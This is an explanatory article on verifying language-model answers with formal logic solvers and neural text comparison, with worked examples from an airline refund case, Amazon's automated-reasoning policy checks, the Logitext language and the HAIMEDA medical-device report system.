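# Checking language-model answers with formal logic and neural text analysis in law, finance and safety

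## What logical and neural checks of an answer are

Language models, the programs behind modern chatbots, write fluent text whether or not it is true. When a wrong answer could cost money or break a law, somebody has to check it first, and software can do part of that work. A symbolic check translates the answer into logical formulas and tests them against written rules. The term also covers simpler fixed tests, such as searching the text for a pattern. A neural check gives the answer to a second trained model, which judges what the words mean. Symbolic checks return the same verdict every time and can identify the rule behind it, but they cover only what the formulas express. A neural check works directly on prose, though it can misread it. In practice the two mix, because a language model usually writes the formulas, and much of the difficulty comes from that step.

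### A refund question

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another page of the same site, however, the policy did not apply to requests made after the trip. Moffatt flew, applied and got no refund. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told him and ordered it to pay $812.02. The airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model, but a language model could easily make the same mistake.

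For a symbolic check, someone first has to write the policy page as a rule: if the customer has completed the trip before applying, no reduced fare is due. The reply is then split into premises, which are the assumed facts, and a conclusion. Here the premises are that the customer has completed the trip and applies within 90 days, and the conclusion is that a reduced fare is due. Under the rule, these premises imply that no reduced fare is due, whatever the number of days, so the program rejects the reply and identifies the rule that the reply breaks.

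A neural check would leave both texts in English. The version that needs the least computation compares their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists a and b, a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. The chatbot's reply and the policy page share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they would probably score high even though one contradicts the other. Embedding similarity therefore helps to find the rule that a reply concerns, but it is a poor guide to whether the reply obeys that rule.

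Natural language inference is a more precise check. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deciding whether a conclusion follows logically from given premises, all in ordinary language. A classifier trained for this task usually picks one of three labels: entailment, contradiction or neutral. The correct label here would be "contradiction".

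A language model can also judge an answer. It receives the policy and the reply in a prompt and returns a verdict, usually with reasons. Model judges can handle long passages and odd wording, but their reasoning can be bad and still persuasive. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), who built a solver-based checker at Amazon, report in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both approved a wrong answer to a question about park admission fees.

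### Formulas and the test for entailment

A formula is a statement in an artificial language with a strict grammar. Once every variable has a value, the formula is either true or false. A set of formulas is satisfiable if some choice of values makes all of them true. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true under every choice of values that makes the premises true.

Suppose the airline's policy can be written as two rules about three yes-or-no variables: Travelled (the customer completed the trip before applying), Late (the application is late) and Due (a reduced fare is due).

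1. If Travelled, then Late.
2. If Late, then not Due.

Three such variables allow eight combinations. Rule 1 excludes the two in which Travelled is true and Late is false. Rule 2 excludes the two in which Late and Due are both true, leaving four.

| Travelled | Late | Due |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | no |
| no | no | yes |
| no | no | no |

If we add the premise that the customer has travelled, only the first row remains. Due is false in that row, so the rules and the premise entail "not Due".

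Listing rows doesn't work when variables hold dates or sums of money, so solvers search for a counterexample instead. To test whether a conclusion C follows from premises P, a solver adds the opposite of C to P and checks whether all the statements can be true together. If they can't, there is no counterexample and C follows. For example, to test the conclusion "not Due", the solver assumes both rules, Travelled, and Due. Travelled gives Late by rule 1, and Late gives "not Due" by rule 2, which contradicts Due. The statements can't all be true, so the set is unsatisfiable and "not Due" follows from the premises.

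The chatbot claimed the opposite, Due. To test that claim, the solver adds "not Due" and finds no contradiction, because the first row of the table satisfies every statement, so Due does not follow. A second run adds Due instead, to show whether the claim is false or only unproven. If the customer has travelled, the second set of statements cannot be satisfied, so the claim is false. If the customer has not said whether they travelled, both sets can be satisfied, and the rules do not settle the claim until the customer supplies that fact.

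This test passes every conclusion if the premises contradict each other, because nothing can then satisfy them, with or without the opposite of C. For example, if someone carelessly added a third rule to the policy, "if Travelled, then Due", a solver would prove both that the traveller gets the reduced fare and that the traveller does not. A careful checker therefore first tests whether the premises can all be true together.

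The usual tool is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether formulas containing numbers, text strings and other types of data can all be true together. The best known is Microsoft's Z3. In an example from *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a solver given x + y = 3 and x − y = 1 over the whole numbers returns x = 2 and y = 1, while x = y + 1 together with y = x + 1 has no solution. An airline's checker can use such a solver to represent "days since issue" as a whole number and test whether it is at most 90.

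### What the proof covers

None of this involves reading English, so something has to turn the sentences into formulas first. Today that is mostly a language model, and the step is called autoformalization. The term first meant translating mathematics for programs that check proofs. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) describe how it has widened to cover any informal text.

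The solver's certainty covers only the formulas. In Moffatt's case, a small change in the translation would hide the mistake. The chatbot said that a customer who had travelled could *submit a ticket* for the lower rate. The translation above treats this as a promise that the fare was due. A more literal one would introduce a new variable, MayApply, which appears in neither rule, so the solver would correctly find no contradiction. The logic is sound in both runs, but only the first catches the mistake, and choosing between them requires judging what an ordinary customer would take the sentence to mean.

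Ye and colleagues promise correct answers only "with respect to the parsed specification". Formulas have no meaning of their own. Brunello and colleagues point out that a name such as LeftOf is a hint to the human reader, and that renaming a formula's symbols P and R leaves it logically the same. If Due means a refund in the rules and a voucher in the translated answer, the solver cannot detect the mismatch. A correct verdict doesn't show that the translation was good either, because wrong formulas sometimes produce the right entailment result.

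Raza and Milic-Frayling, in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, say that no check can formally guarantee that a formula matches the original text, because natural language is informal and often ambiguous. Checks can still provide evidence of varying strength. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a formula back into English, formalize that English again and use a solver to compare the two formulas. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines a model's judgement, back-translation and mechanical tests, on the ground that no single check establishes faithfulness.

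### Counting a checker's mistakes

Any checker that includes a translation step or a neural judge can err, so its users need to know how often and in which direction. One of the methods Bayless and colleagues tested was a single language model acting as judge on 522 question-and-answer pairs. Their counts add up to 1,566 verdicts, three for each pair.

| | Judge approves | Judge does not approve |
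|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 560 | 487 |
| Answer is wrong | 81 | 438 |

Precision is the share of approved answers that are right: 560 out of 641, or 87.4%. Recall is the share of right answers that the judge approves: 560 out of 1,047, or 53.5%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it approves: 81 out of 519, or 15.6%. (The same researchers prefer to count wrong approvals against all verdicts, which gives a "soundness" of 94.8%.)

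Precision depends heavily on what share of the incoming answers are correct. If this judge kept the same recall and false-positive rate but checked answers from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, its precision would rise to about 98%. The judge would be no better than before, since it would still let through nearly one in six wrong answers.

### From statutes in Prolog to checking answers

Formal rules for legal questions are much older than language models. In 1983 a group at Imperial College London wrote a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of rules of the form "A if B and C". To check whether A holds, Prolog works backwards to the conditions and tries to establish each one. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) gives the first clause roughly as follows: x is a British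 citizen if x was born in the United Kingdom, on or after the day the Act came into force, and a parent of x was then a citizen or settled there. The program asked the user for facts that were not in the Act. It assumed that vague conditions were met and included them in its answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

Exceptions were harder to handle because Prolog treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails. This works only where the law lists all the cases. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the country has a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Under Prolog's simple treatment of "not", unknown parents counted as parents who did not qualify, so the infant was denied the citizenship that the Act meant to give. An SMT solver does not treat unproven statements as false, so it more often returns an inconclusive result.

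The group also ran into the translation problem, although people rather than models were doing the translating. They repeatedly had to rewrite earlier rules to accommodate later sections of the Act. Even "x is a parent of y" needed a date, because a marriage could make a child legitimate after birth. Sergot and colleagues observed that theorems can be derived rigorously from axioms, but "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves". Tiscornia (1995), in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming Workshop at the ICLP 94 Conference*, describes the project as the first and best known of its kind and mentions an Italian successor, Esplex. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, add Canadian and American efforts and attribute Prolog's place in legal expert systems to the fact that people can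 still read its rules.

In 2023, language models took over the translating in three systems that used a solver to *produce* answers. In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) had a model write out a problem's facts, rules and question in symbolic form, passed these to a solver, and turned the result back into English. With GPT-4, the system correctly answered 78.9% of the expert-written logic problems in a set called FOLIO, against 70.6% when the model reasoned step by step in prose. On questions from the American law school admission test, the figures were 43.0% and 35.1%, and only about a third of GPT-4's formulations ran. Sending the solver's error messages back to the model helped only a little, since they can expose bad grammar but not a wrong meaning. On FOLIO, this raised the share of formulations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, while accuracy among those that ran slipped from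 80.4% to 79.9%.

LINC (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) sent ten translations of each problem to a theorem prover and took a majority vote. On FOLIO with GPT-4, it did about as well overall as step-by-step reasoning in prose, but made different kinds of mistakes. When it answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for prose, but its recall on such problems was 60%, compared with 75%. The translations tended to lose information rather than invent it. In one problem, people who read books gain knowledge and Harry has read *Walden*, but no formula stated that Harry was a person, so the prover answered "uncertain". For a checker, losing a fact is better than inventing one, but losing a condition or an exception from a rule can just as easily let a wrong answer through.

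SatLM, the third system, used the Z3 solver to detect when the formulas contradicted each other or allowed more than one answer. In either case, the system could abstain.

These scores are out of date because they come from GPT-4 and earlier models. With stronger models, the solver soon became unnecessary for some problems but remained valuable for others. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) found that GPT-4o, which is also an old model now, solved 8.9% of hard logic-grid puzzles by reasoning in prose and 62.1% by writing constraints for a solver. On science questions that rely on unstated everyday knowledge, it did better in prose, answering 81.8% correctly, compared with 27.4% through Prolog.

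Even a model that reasons well does not show its user which answers to trust, and later work has tried to add that information. Raza and Milic-Frayling's 2025 system returns each answer with a yes-or-no mark for "verified". It has the model invent small concrete cases for each condition in a problem, then uses Z3 to check that the formulas allow the cases they should and exclude the rest. On the law school questions, with GPT-4, it marked 21.7% of its answers as verified. Of those, 94% matched the answer key, and all of them did once the researchers had corrected errors in the dataset. Bayless and colleagues separate answering from checking by having a chatbot write the reply and using the solver only to test it against the company's rules.

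## Choosing a logical or a neural check for each kind of claim

Even a short answer usually contains several kinds of claim. For example, an airline's chatbot might write: "Your ticket KT-20931 of 3 May cost $900 and the bereavement fare is $520, so we owe you $380. You qualify because you applied before you travelled. We will pay within a reasonable time." A program can look up the ticket number and redo the subtraction. Once someone has translated the policy into formal logic, a solver can test whether the customer qualifies. Neither the program nor the solver can determine how long a "reasonable time" is. Checking these claims also won't show whether the chatbot should have asked for a death certificate, because the answer doesn't mention one.

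| Property of the answer | Suitable check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, dates, amounts | Pattern matching and exact comparison with a record | The pattern does not cover the format |
| Arithmetic | Recalculation from source figures | Wrong formula, unit or year |
| Application of a stated rule | Solver | Wrong translation of the rule or the answer |
| Internal consistency | Solver, for claims in formulas | No formula connects the two claims |
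| Support in a source text | Entailment classifier or model judge | A plausible invention resembles the source |
| Omissions | List of required items; for prose, a neural comparison | Nobody listed the item |
| Vague terms such as "reasonable" | Model judge or a person | Judges disagree |
| Facts that no rule states | Retrieval of a trusted source, then a test of support | The source is silent or wrong |

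### Claims that a program can settle

Identifiers, dates and amounts are the easiest to check. The right value is in some record, so a program only has to find the value in the answer and compare the two. It finds values by matching patterns, such as "two letters, a hyphen and five digits" for a ticket number.

A language model could make the same comparison and would usually get it right. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, measured what a user loses by relying on one. They started from 112 short texts whose arguments people had already diagrammed, with links to show which statement supports or attacks which. They then damaged copies of the diagrams, for example by deleting a required field, duplicating an identifier or making an argument support itself in a circle. A model reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, found every duplicated identifier and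 97% of the circles. However, it also objected to 11 of the 112 undamaged diagrams, and on 6% of them its verdict changed between identical requests. A conventional program made no mistakes and took about a millisecond, against nearly three seconds for the model. (The program could hardly fail, since the researchers planted only the kinds of damage that it tests for.)

A second experiment exposed a gap in both methods. The same model produced new diagrams and had to label each argument with its type. Several other fields had a list of permitted values, and the model always used values from those lists. The argument-type field accepted any text, and in 24 of the 112 diagrams the model entered something that is not a recognized type. Neither the program nor the reviewer could detect these errors, because nobody had supplied a list of types.

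Arithmetic is just as exact if the formula is right. *VeriFin* (2026), a system for checking financial claims, keeps the facts and formulas used in the check separate from the model's answer. It accepts a formula only from the question, the company's filing or a curated list of financial measures, and abstains if these sources leave the formula unclear. A language model still proposes which figures, units and reporting periods to use in the formula.

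A solver can apply a stated rule only if the rule's conditions are written as typed variables. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a checker that works this way. According to its *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a variable can hold a yes-or-no value, a whole number, a decimal number or one value from a fixed list, such as the types of leave an employer grants. Almost any condition can be written as a yes-or-no variable, including "the delay was reasonable". The solver will reason correctly with that variable, but something else has to determine whether the delay was reasonable.

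A solver can also test whether an answer's claims are consistent with each other, but it misses a contradiction between a number and a word unless a formula connects them. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one claim that X is greater than 10 and another that X is a small single-digit number. The paper's system uses a language model to write the connecting formula, so this test also depends partly on a model's interpretation of the claims.

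### Claims that depend on meaning

Testing whether a source supports a sentence requires a neural check, preferably an entailment classifier or a model judge, because the same fact can be worded differently in each. For example, a pump that "stopped during use" in an engineer's notes may appear as "failing in operation" in the report. No simple pattern will match these phrases, although a reader would recognize that they mean the same thing.

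Omissions are harder to check because there is no text to examine. A program can find them reliably only if somebody has listed what the answer must contain, such as the required fields on a form. For ordinary prose, the checker has to search the answer for a counterpart to each statement in the source, then decide whether any missing statement matters.

A solver can't evaluate vague terms. AWS warns customers that automated reasoning cannot handle ambiguous situations and does not suit "subjective decisions that require human judgment". Singh and colleagues send vague claims, as well as claims about probability and common sense, to a panel of model judges. A company can sometimes avoid this problem by replacing "within a reasonable time" with "within 30 days" in its own policy, but it can't rewrite a statute.

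Solvers are also poorly suited to checking facts that no rule states. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that translation into solver formulas raised accuracy by as much as 34.8% on logical tasks but lowered it by as much as 44.5% on factual ones. For factual claims, the practical alternative is to retrieve a trusted document and test whether it supports the claim.

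### Combining the checks

Since most answers contain several of these kinds of claim, a working system needs more than one check. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, describe three arrangements. In one, a symbolic gate examines the input before a language model writes anything, which saves computing time and prevents the model from inventing missing facts. In another, the system checks the finished text and chooses the method by type of claim, with exact comparison for a date and a neural check for a sentence.

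Both kinds of processing can also run in parallel, as they do when the two researchers search old reports in HAIMEDA, their system for drafting damage reports on medical devices. One process uses pattern matching to find report numbers and device types in a question while another computes the question's embedding. The program then ranks only the chapters of matching reports by similarity. Filtering by chapter type also matters, because a correct sentence from a technical data sheet cannot support a conclusion about liability.

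Bąba and Chudziak would run the checks in order of the resources they need, starting with exact tests and then a solver. A model would review only what passes both. They would reserve debate between models, and finally human judgement, for cases that are still uncertain. They tested the exact program and the model reviewer separately, so the benefit of the whole sequence is still a prediction. *VeryTrace* (2026) also combines deterministic checks with model audits, and uses the results to locate faulty steps in a model's reasoning for repair. A check after generation doesn't have to block an answer. AWS explains that Amazon's checker only returns its findings, and the customer's own software has to act on them.

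### Logitext: a solver that calls a language model

In these arrangements the solver and the language model do separate jobs. Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, let them take turns. Their language, Logitext, is meant for documents that are only partly logical, such as a content-moderation policy. In their main example, a message is disruptive if it addresses a group (C1), if the policy protects that group, for instance as a nationality (C2), and if the message shows bias (C3), violence (C4) or genocidal intent (C5). Somebody marks these clauses in the policy and leaves their wording alone. Only the connections between them become logic:

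disruptive = C1 and C2 and (C3 or C4 or C5)

A language model checks a finished message by judging each clause, and the formula combines the judgements. For example, "Americans love ice cream" addresses a group defined by nationality, so C1 and C2 are true. The other three clauses are false, so the message is not disruptive. Some clauses depend on earlier results. The same policy treats a message as an immediate threat if it expresses "a violent or genocidal intention" and somebody is at risk, so the model judging that clause also receives the value of "C4 or C5".

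Logitext can also work in reverse, writing messages that fit the policy. Z3 chooses a permitted combination of truth values, for example biased but neither violent nor genocidal. A language model writes a message to match, judges it clause by clause, and revises it if any judgement differs from the chosen value. If the message still doesn't fit after a set number of rounds, Z3 excludes that combination and proposes another. The messages could be used to test a moderation policy on a wide range of cases. When GPT-5, since overtaken by newer models, had to list the permitted combinations without Z3, it missed more than 99% of those that Z3 could find.

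The benefit for judging existing texts is much less clear. Oh and colleagues gave GPT-4o five legal classification tasks with 100 examples each. They compared Logitext with two alternatives, an ordinary prompt containing a few solved examples and a prompt that made the model write solver code for the whole task.

| Legal task | Ordinary prompting | Solver code for everything | Logitext |
|---|---|---|---|
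| Warranty duration | 50% | 19% | 61% |
| Federal court jurisdiction | 76% | 35% | 83% |
| Housing law | 50% | 34% | 60% |
| Supply-chain disclosure: verification | 58% | 2% | 59% |
| Supply-chain disclosure: certification | 72% | 57% | 33% |

Logitext did best on four of these five tasks, and on three of five general language tasks with 50 examples each. But it tended to do much worse than the best method on the other three, and its average accuracy over all ten tasks was 62%, slightly below the 64% for ordinary prompting. It also did better on content moderation, but that test used only 12 messages per policy. The low scores for solver code suggest that leaving difficult clauses in plain text is at least better than translating everything into formulas.

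Oh and colleagues attribute most of Logitext's failures to misjudging individual clauses. In some of these cases, GPT-4o found the right answer by reading the whole text at once. Other errors came from the markup, which treated a list of examples as a list of requirements.

The effect of a wrong judgement depends on its place in the formula. If a message attacks a nationality and the model wrongly adds that it attacks a gender, C2 is true either way. If the message attacks no protected group, the same mistake makes C2 true when it should be false. In a small test with GPT-4.1-nano, the researchers put each message through a fuller version of the policy 100 times. The model usually judged each clause correctly every time or wrongly every time, so repetition would seldom have exposed an error. The researchers suggest rewording the clauses that the model consistently misjudges.

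### HAIMEDA: checking reports on damaged medical devices

HAIMEDA uses logic and neural methods at different stages. Its user is a publicly appointed and sworn expert in Germany, whose reports go to insurers, courts and public authorities. Confidentiality rules bar him from sending case files to an outside service, so the system runs on a single computer. It uses a small model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 further trained on 899 old reports.

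#### The input gate

Before the model drafts an account of the damage, the gate tests whether the expert has entered enough facts. One rule accepts either of two combinations:

(device type and serial number and category) or (category and damage description and party involved)

The gate evaluates this with a tableau, a proof method that breaks a formula into parts. Parts joined by "and" stay on the same branch and must all hold. At an "or" the tableau splits, and only one branch has to succeed. If the serial number is missing, the left branch fails but the right one can still succeed. If the category is missing, both fail and the system does not generate the text. Another rule requires the expert to also enter a failure mode and a risk class if the input contains a safety-critical word. Minor gaps produce a warning, but the expert can continue.

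Sigloch and Benzmüller maintain that this goes beyond ordinary if-then checks, because some rules concern whole groups of conditions, such as a limit on how many may deviate from what the rules specify. But by the time the tableau evaluates a formula like the one above, the program has already determined whether each field has content, so there is nothing left to search for and an ordinary if-statement would return the same answer. The system is convenient mainly because its rules sit in a configuration file, where they can differ from chapter to chapter. In *Leveraging AI in Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch, 2025), the master's thesis behind the system, Sigloch mentions switching from SMT solvers to custom checks when limitations emerged. The two-branch rule tests only whether the fields have content, so it would pass a wrong serial number.

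#### Three errors to look for in a draft

The tableau is not used after the model has written its draft. The program extracts dates, numbers, identifiers, short phrases and longer statements from both the expert's input and the draft, then compares them. Items found only in the input may be omissions, and items found only in the draft may be inventions.

Suppose the expert's notes date the damage to 2026-04-03, give the serial number KX-4471-B, and include the sentence "The technician found a crack in the housing." The draft has the date 03.04.2026, the serial number KX-4417-B, and the sentence "Improper cleaning caused the crack in the housing."

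The date should pass. HAIMEDA recognizes more than fifteen German and English date formats and compares variants of each date. The German format puts the day first, so both versions mean 3 April. An American reader would take the second for 4 March, so even an exact comparison depends on someone having chosen the right convention.

Two digits in the serial number are swapped. A person could easily overlook this, but an exact comparison flags it if the program has recognized both strings as serial numbers. If the draft had "KX 4417 B" and the pattern required hyphens, the program would skip the altered number and report only that the original was missing.

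For the sentence about cleaning, HAIMEDA uses five measures of similarity. Three measure shared vocabulary: the overlap of all words, the overlap of keywords, and TF-IDF, which gives more weight to rarer words. The other two are a measure of similarity in meaning, adapted to the subject, and a score based on the straight-line distance between two embeddings. HAIMEDA computes a combined score as a weighted sum of the five and a confidence value from how closely they agree. By default, a "moderate match" requires a combined score above 45% and a confidence above 40%.

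These percentages are not probabilities. The distance score, for example, is (1 − d/2) × 100. Two embeddings of length 1 at right angles have d = √2, so even sentences with unrelated meanings can score about 29%. Agreement among the measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because three of them count much the same thing. The invented sentence could well pass even though the notes give no cause for the damage, because it shares five of its eight words with the sentence in the notes and concerns the same crack. An entailment classifier would be better here because it should label the pair "neutral".

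HAIMEDA also calculates an overall score by dividing the total weight of the verified items by the total weight of all items. Each date or identifier has a weight of 0.5, each number 0.4, and each phrase or statement 0.2. If the program catches both errors in the example, the score is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2), or 42%. If it accepts the invented sentence, the score rises to 58%. The weights reflect how reliable each check is, not how much an error matters, so an invented cause of damage that could decide an insurance claim counts for less than half as much as a date.

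The editor uses green for accepted items, violet for items the program has already replaced, and red for doubtful ones. The expert reviews the corrections and must sign off on the report before anyone can use it.

#### How many errors it caught

Sigloch and Benzmüller tested the checks by changing values in authentic material, inserting plausible falsehoods and removing important information. They ran each component 100 times.

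| Component | Method | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate | Tableau | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | Semantic rules | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | Five similarity measures | 72% | 65% |

The gate's 100% means it detected every missing input that its rules required. More surprisingly, exact comparison missed 17% of the invented dates, numbers and identifiers. Sigloch attributes this to gaps in the patterns and expects the detection rate to approach 100% as their coverage improves.

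The difficult statements included those with slightly altered identifiers, stock phrases from old reports that did not fit the new case, and added details with no basis in the input. The expert also rated the detection of dates, identifiers and numbers higher, at 4.5 out of 5, than the checking of statements, at 2.5. The statement check took 16.6 seconds per chapter, while the symbolic checks took less than 20 milliseconds.

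None of these figures shows how often HAIMEDA flags correct text. The tests included correct statements to measure this, but neither the paper, including its appendix, nor the evaluation chapter of the thesis gives a false-alarm rate. That is a serious gap, because a checker that flagged every sentence would catch 100% of inventions. If a chapter contained 50 statements, two of them invented, a system with a 72% detection rate would flag one or two of the inventions. If it also flagged a tenth of the 48 correct statements, it would raise about five false alarms, and most of its warnings would be wrong.

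#### Time saved

Walter Sigloch, the expert who had also helped define the system's requirements, timed himself on three reports with HAIMEDA and three comparable ones without it.

| Task | Without HAIMEDA | With HAIMEDA |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Research | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| Final review | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Total | 10 hours | 7 hours |

The net time saving was 30%, not counting 2.25 hours of initial training. With one expert and six reports, this is only a rough indication of what other users might save. It is also a poor measure of the checks' value, since the time saved came from drafting and research, while review took twice as long. The researchers did no ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, so the study can't show how many errors would have reached the final report without the gate, the patterns or the similarity scores. The extra hour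 of review could come from false alarms, slow corrections, or the care that a sworn expert must take with model-written text.

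## Turning a rule document into formal rules

HAIMEDA's rules fit in a configuration file, but a staff handbook or an insurance policy may contain hundreds of rules, scattered over many pages and written for people who can infer what the author meant. A solver can't test an answer against such a document until somebody has rewritten it as a policy model, which is a list of typed variables and a set of logical rules about them. A mistake in rewriting a rule affects every later answer that depends on it.

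### Amazon's Policy Model Creator

Bayless and colleagues describe a program called the Policy Model Creator, which uses language models for most of this work. It first splits the document into passages, because models reason less reliably over long texts full of irrelevant material. A model then picks out the statements in each passage that can be expressed in logic and writes them in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. SMT-LIB puts an operator before the things it applies to, so "if x, then y" becomes (=> x y).

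The researchers' example is a park's price list. The low-season fee is 75% of the regular one, which becomes:

(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))

The model also gives each variable a type and a description in plain English. Visitors can pay up to half of their "final admission" with credits, and the rule for this is:

(<= (* 2.0 customerCredits) admissionFeeAfterDiscount)

The price list leaves it unclear whether "final admission" includes tax, but the translation resolves this ambiguity by describing admissionFeeAfterDiscount as the fee before tax.

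The rules cannot contain "all" or "some", which Bayless and colleagues left out because policies written for people seldom need them in complicated ways. A policy model therefore describes one case at a time, and a condition such as "every passenger on the booking has signed" has to become a single yes-or-no variable.

If a rule is malformed, the program sends it back to the model with the error and asks for a correction. This fixes only the rule's form, so the rule may still misstate the document. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a grammar that constrained the model's output raised the share of exactly correct translations only from 44.1% to 44.5%.

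Since the model translates each passage separately, it may give the same concept several names. The program computes an embedding for every variable, groups the variables by cosine similarity and replaces each group with a single variable. If two variables have the same name but belong to different groups, it renames them. Finally, it collects all the rules and drops exact duplicates.

Some duplicate variables can remain after this step. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of tenureMonths and monthsOfService, which both measure how long an employee has worked. If a policy contains both, a rule about one has no effect on the other, and a contradiction between the two rules goes unnoticed. Merging variables with different meanings also causes errors. "Days since booking" and "days since travel" have similar descriptions, but a program that merged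 them would apply each deadline to both dates.

### Checking the rules before use

Bayless and colleagues provide a linter, a program that searches the finished rules for structural faults. It reports variables that no rule uses, and it runs a solver to find contradictions. Some contradictions affect only certain people. For example, AWS's guide has these two rules:

(=> isFullTime eligibleForLeave)

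(=> (<= tenureMonths 6) (not eligibleForLeave))

Both rules can be true of a part-time employee, so the policy as a whole is satisfiable. They clash only for full-time employees in their first six months. Amazon's product now flags such conflicts in a quality report, and AWS suggests merging the two into a single rule that full-time employees with more than six months of service are eligible. This removes the clash, but it also removes the rule that newcomers are not eligible. If a chatbot offers leave to a full-time employee who started three months ago, the solver can no longer prove the answer wrong. Keeping the second rule and adding the six-month condition to the first would be safer.

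The Policy Model Creator also turns each rule back into English so that people can read it. It uses fixed templates such as "if … then …" instead of a language model, which might hide a mistake or add one. A reviewer who finds a fault can describe it in ordinary English, and a language model then revises the rule. The product also generates a fidelity report, which AWS designed for experts who can't read formal logic. The report links each rule to the sentences that support it and gives scores for coverage and accuracy. Its most useful part may be the list of source sentences that produced no rule, because omissions are hard to notice from the rules alone.

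Reviewers who read through the formal rules will still miss some errors. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* includes an example rule with a comment granting parental leave to employees with "12+ months" of service, but the formula beneath it requires tenureMonths > 12, which excludes employees with exactly 12 months.

A test at the boundary would expose this mistake. The solver can generate such test cases by finding values that the rules allow, for example a full-time employee with 12 months of service and no right to leave. A person who knows the policy then decides whether the case should be possible. This test involves no translation by a language model, so a case that should be impossible means that the rules are wrong or incomplete. However, the solver can only vary what the rules have variables for, so if the language model left out the condition that the employee must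 give notice, no generated case will mention notice.

Written tests consist of a question, an answer and the expected verdict. They go through the whole checker, including the translation of the answer. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends running them after the generated cases, because a failure is harder to diagnose when either the rules or the translation could be wrong. For example, the translation might turn "2 years" into 2 months because the variable's description omitted the unit.

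Amazon has since automated some of the repairs. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes a policy that wrongly approved parental leave for a part-time employee with eight months of service, because its only relevant rule granted leave after six months and did not exclude part-time staff. Given the source document and a failing test, the software proposes changes to the rules and keeps trying until the tests pass. A person must approve the result. A policy can pass its tests and still diverge from the document, so AWS advises customers to compare the fidelity reports from before and after the change.

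### Reviewing a long document

Bayless and colleagues also ran the Policy Model Creator on a 274-page document. It produced 600 data types, 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, a little over five rules per page. These figures measure the policy model's size, not its accuracy. Even if 99% of the rules were correct, a reviewer would still have to find about 15 wrong ones.

Comparing all 1,467 rules with the source would take about 73 hours at three minutes per rule. Even that would not be a full review, because rules interact and there are more than a million pairs. A solver can search for contradictions, but it can miss wrong rules that are consistent with each other. Bayless and colleagues acknowledge that policies of this size are hard for people to vet, and that tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are difficult to formalize without human help.

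Amazon's own product would not accept this policy model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* lists a maximum of 500 rules, 200 variables and 100 tests per policy. A customer with a long handbook therefore has to split it by subject, which makes each part easier to review but hides any conflicts between parts. A policy with the full 500 rules could have only one test for every five rules. AWS recommends starting with one section of the document and testing it before adding the next, because it considers ten well-tested rules more useful than a hundred untested ones.

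### An airline's refund policy

The best evidence on human review comes from a test that used a refund policy from the airline Ryanair. Bayless and colleagues made two models of the policy, one that was the program's unedited output and one that a person had revised. They tested both on sentences copied from the policy, on questions and answers from a language model, and on questions and answers written by three people.

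One answer concerned a passenger whom the airline had denied boarding. The flight left without the passenger, and the answer correctly promised a refund. The checker returned "Impossible", its verdict for premises that contradict the policy model, and identified two rules:

1. If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, no refund is due.
2. If the airline denied the passenger boarding, a refund is due.

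The policy opens with the general rule and lists its exceptions later. A human reader understands that an exception overrides the rule. In ordinary logic both apply at once, which would imply that no passenger was ever denied boarding on a flight that operated. Splitting the document makes this kind of mistake likely, because the model may translate the general rule before processing the exceptions.

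AWS explains that its rules have no order of priority, so an exception has to appear in the general rule itself. The first rule would become "no refund is due if the flight operated, the passenger did not travel *and the airline did not deny boarding*." Every other exception has to be added in the same way.

The contradiction blocked a correct answer, which is inconvenient but fairly safe. Without the test for contradictory premises, the checker would also have approved wrong answers about such passengers.

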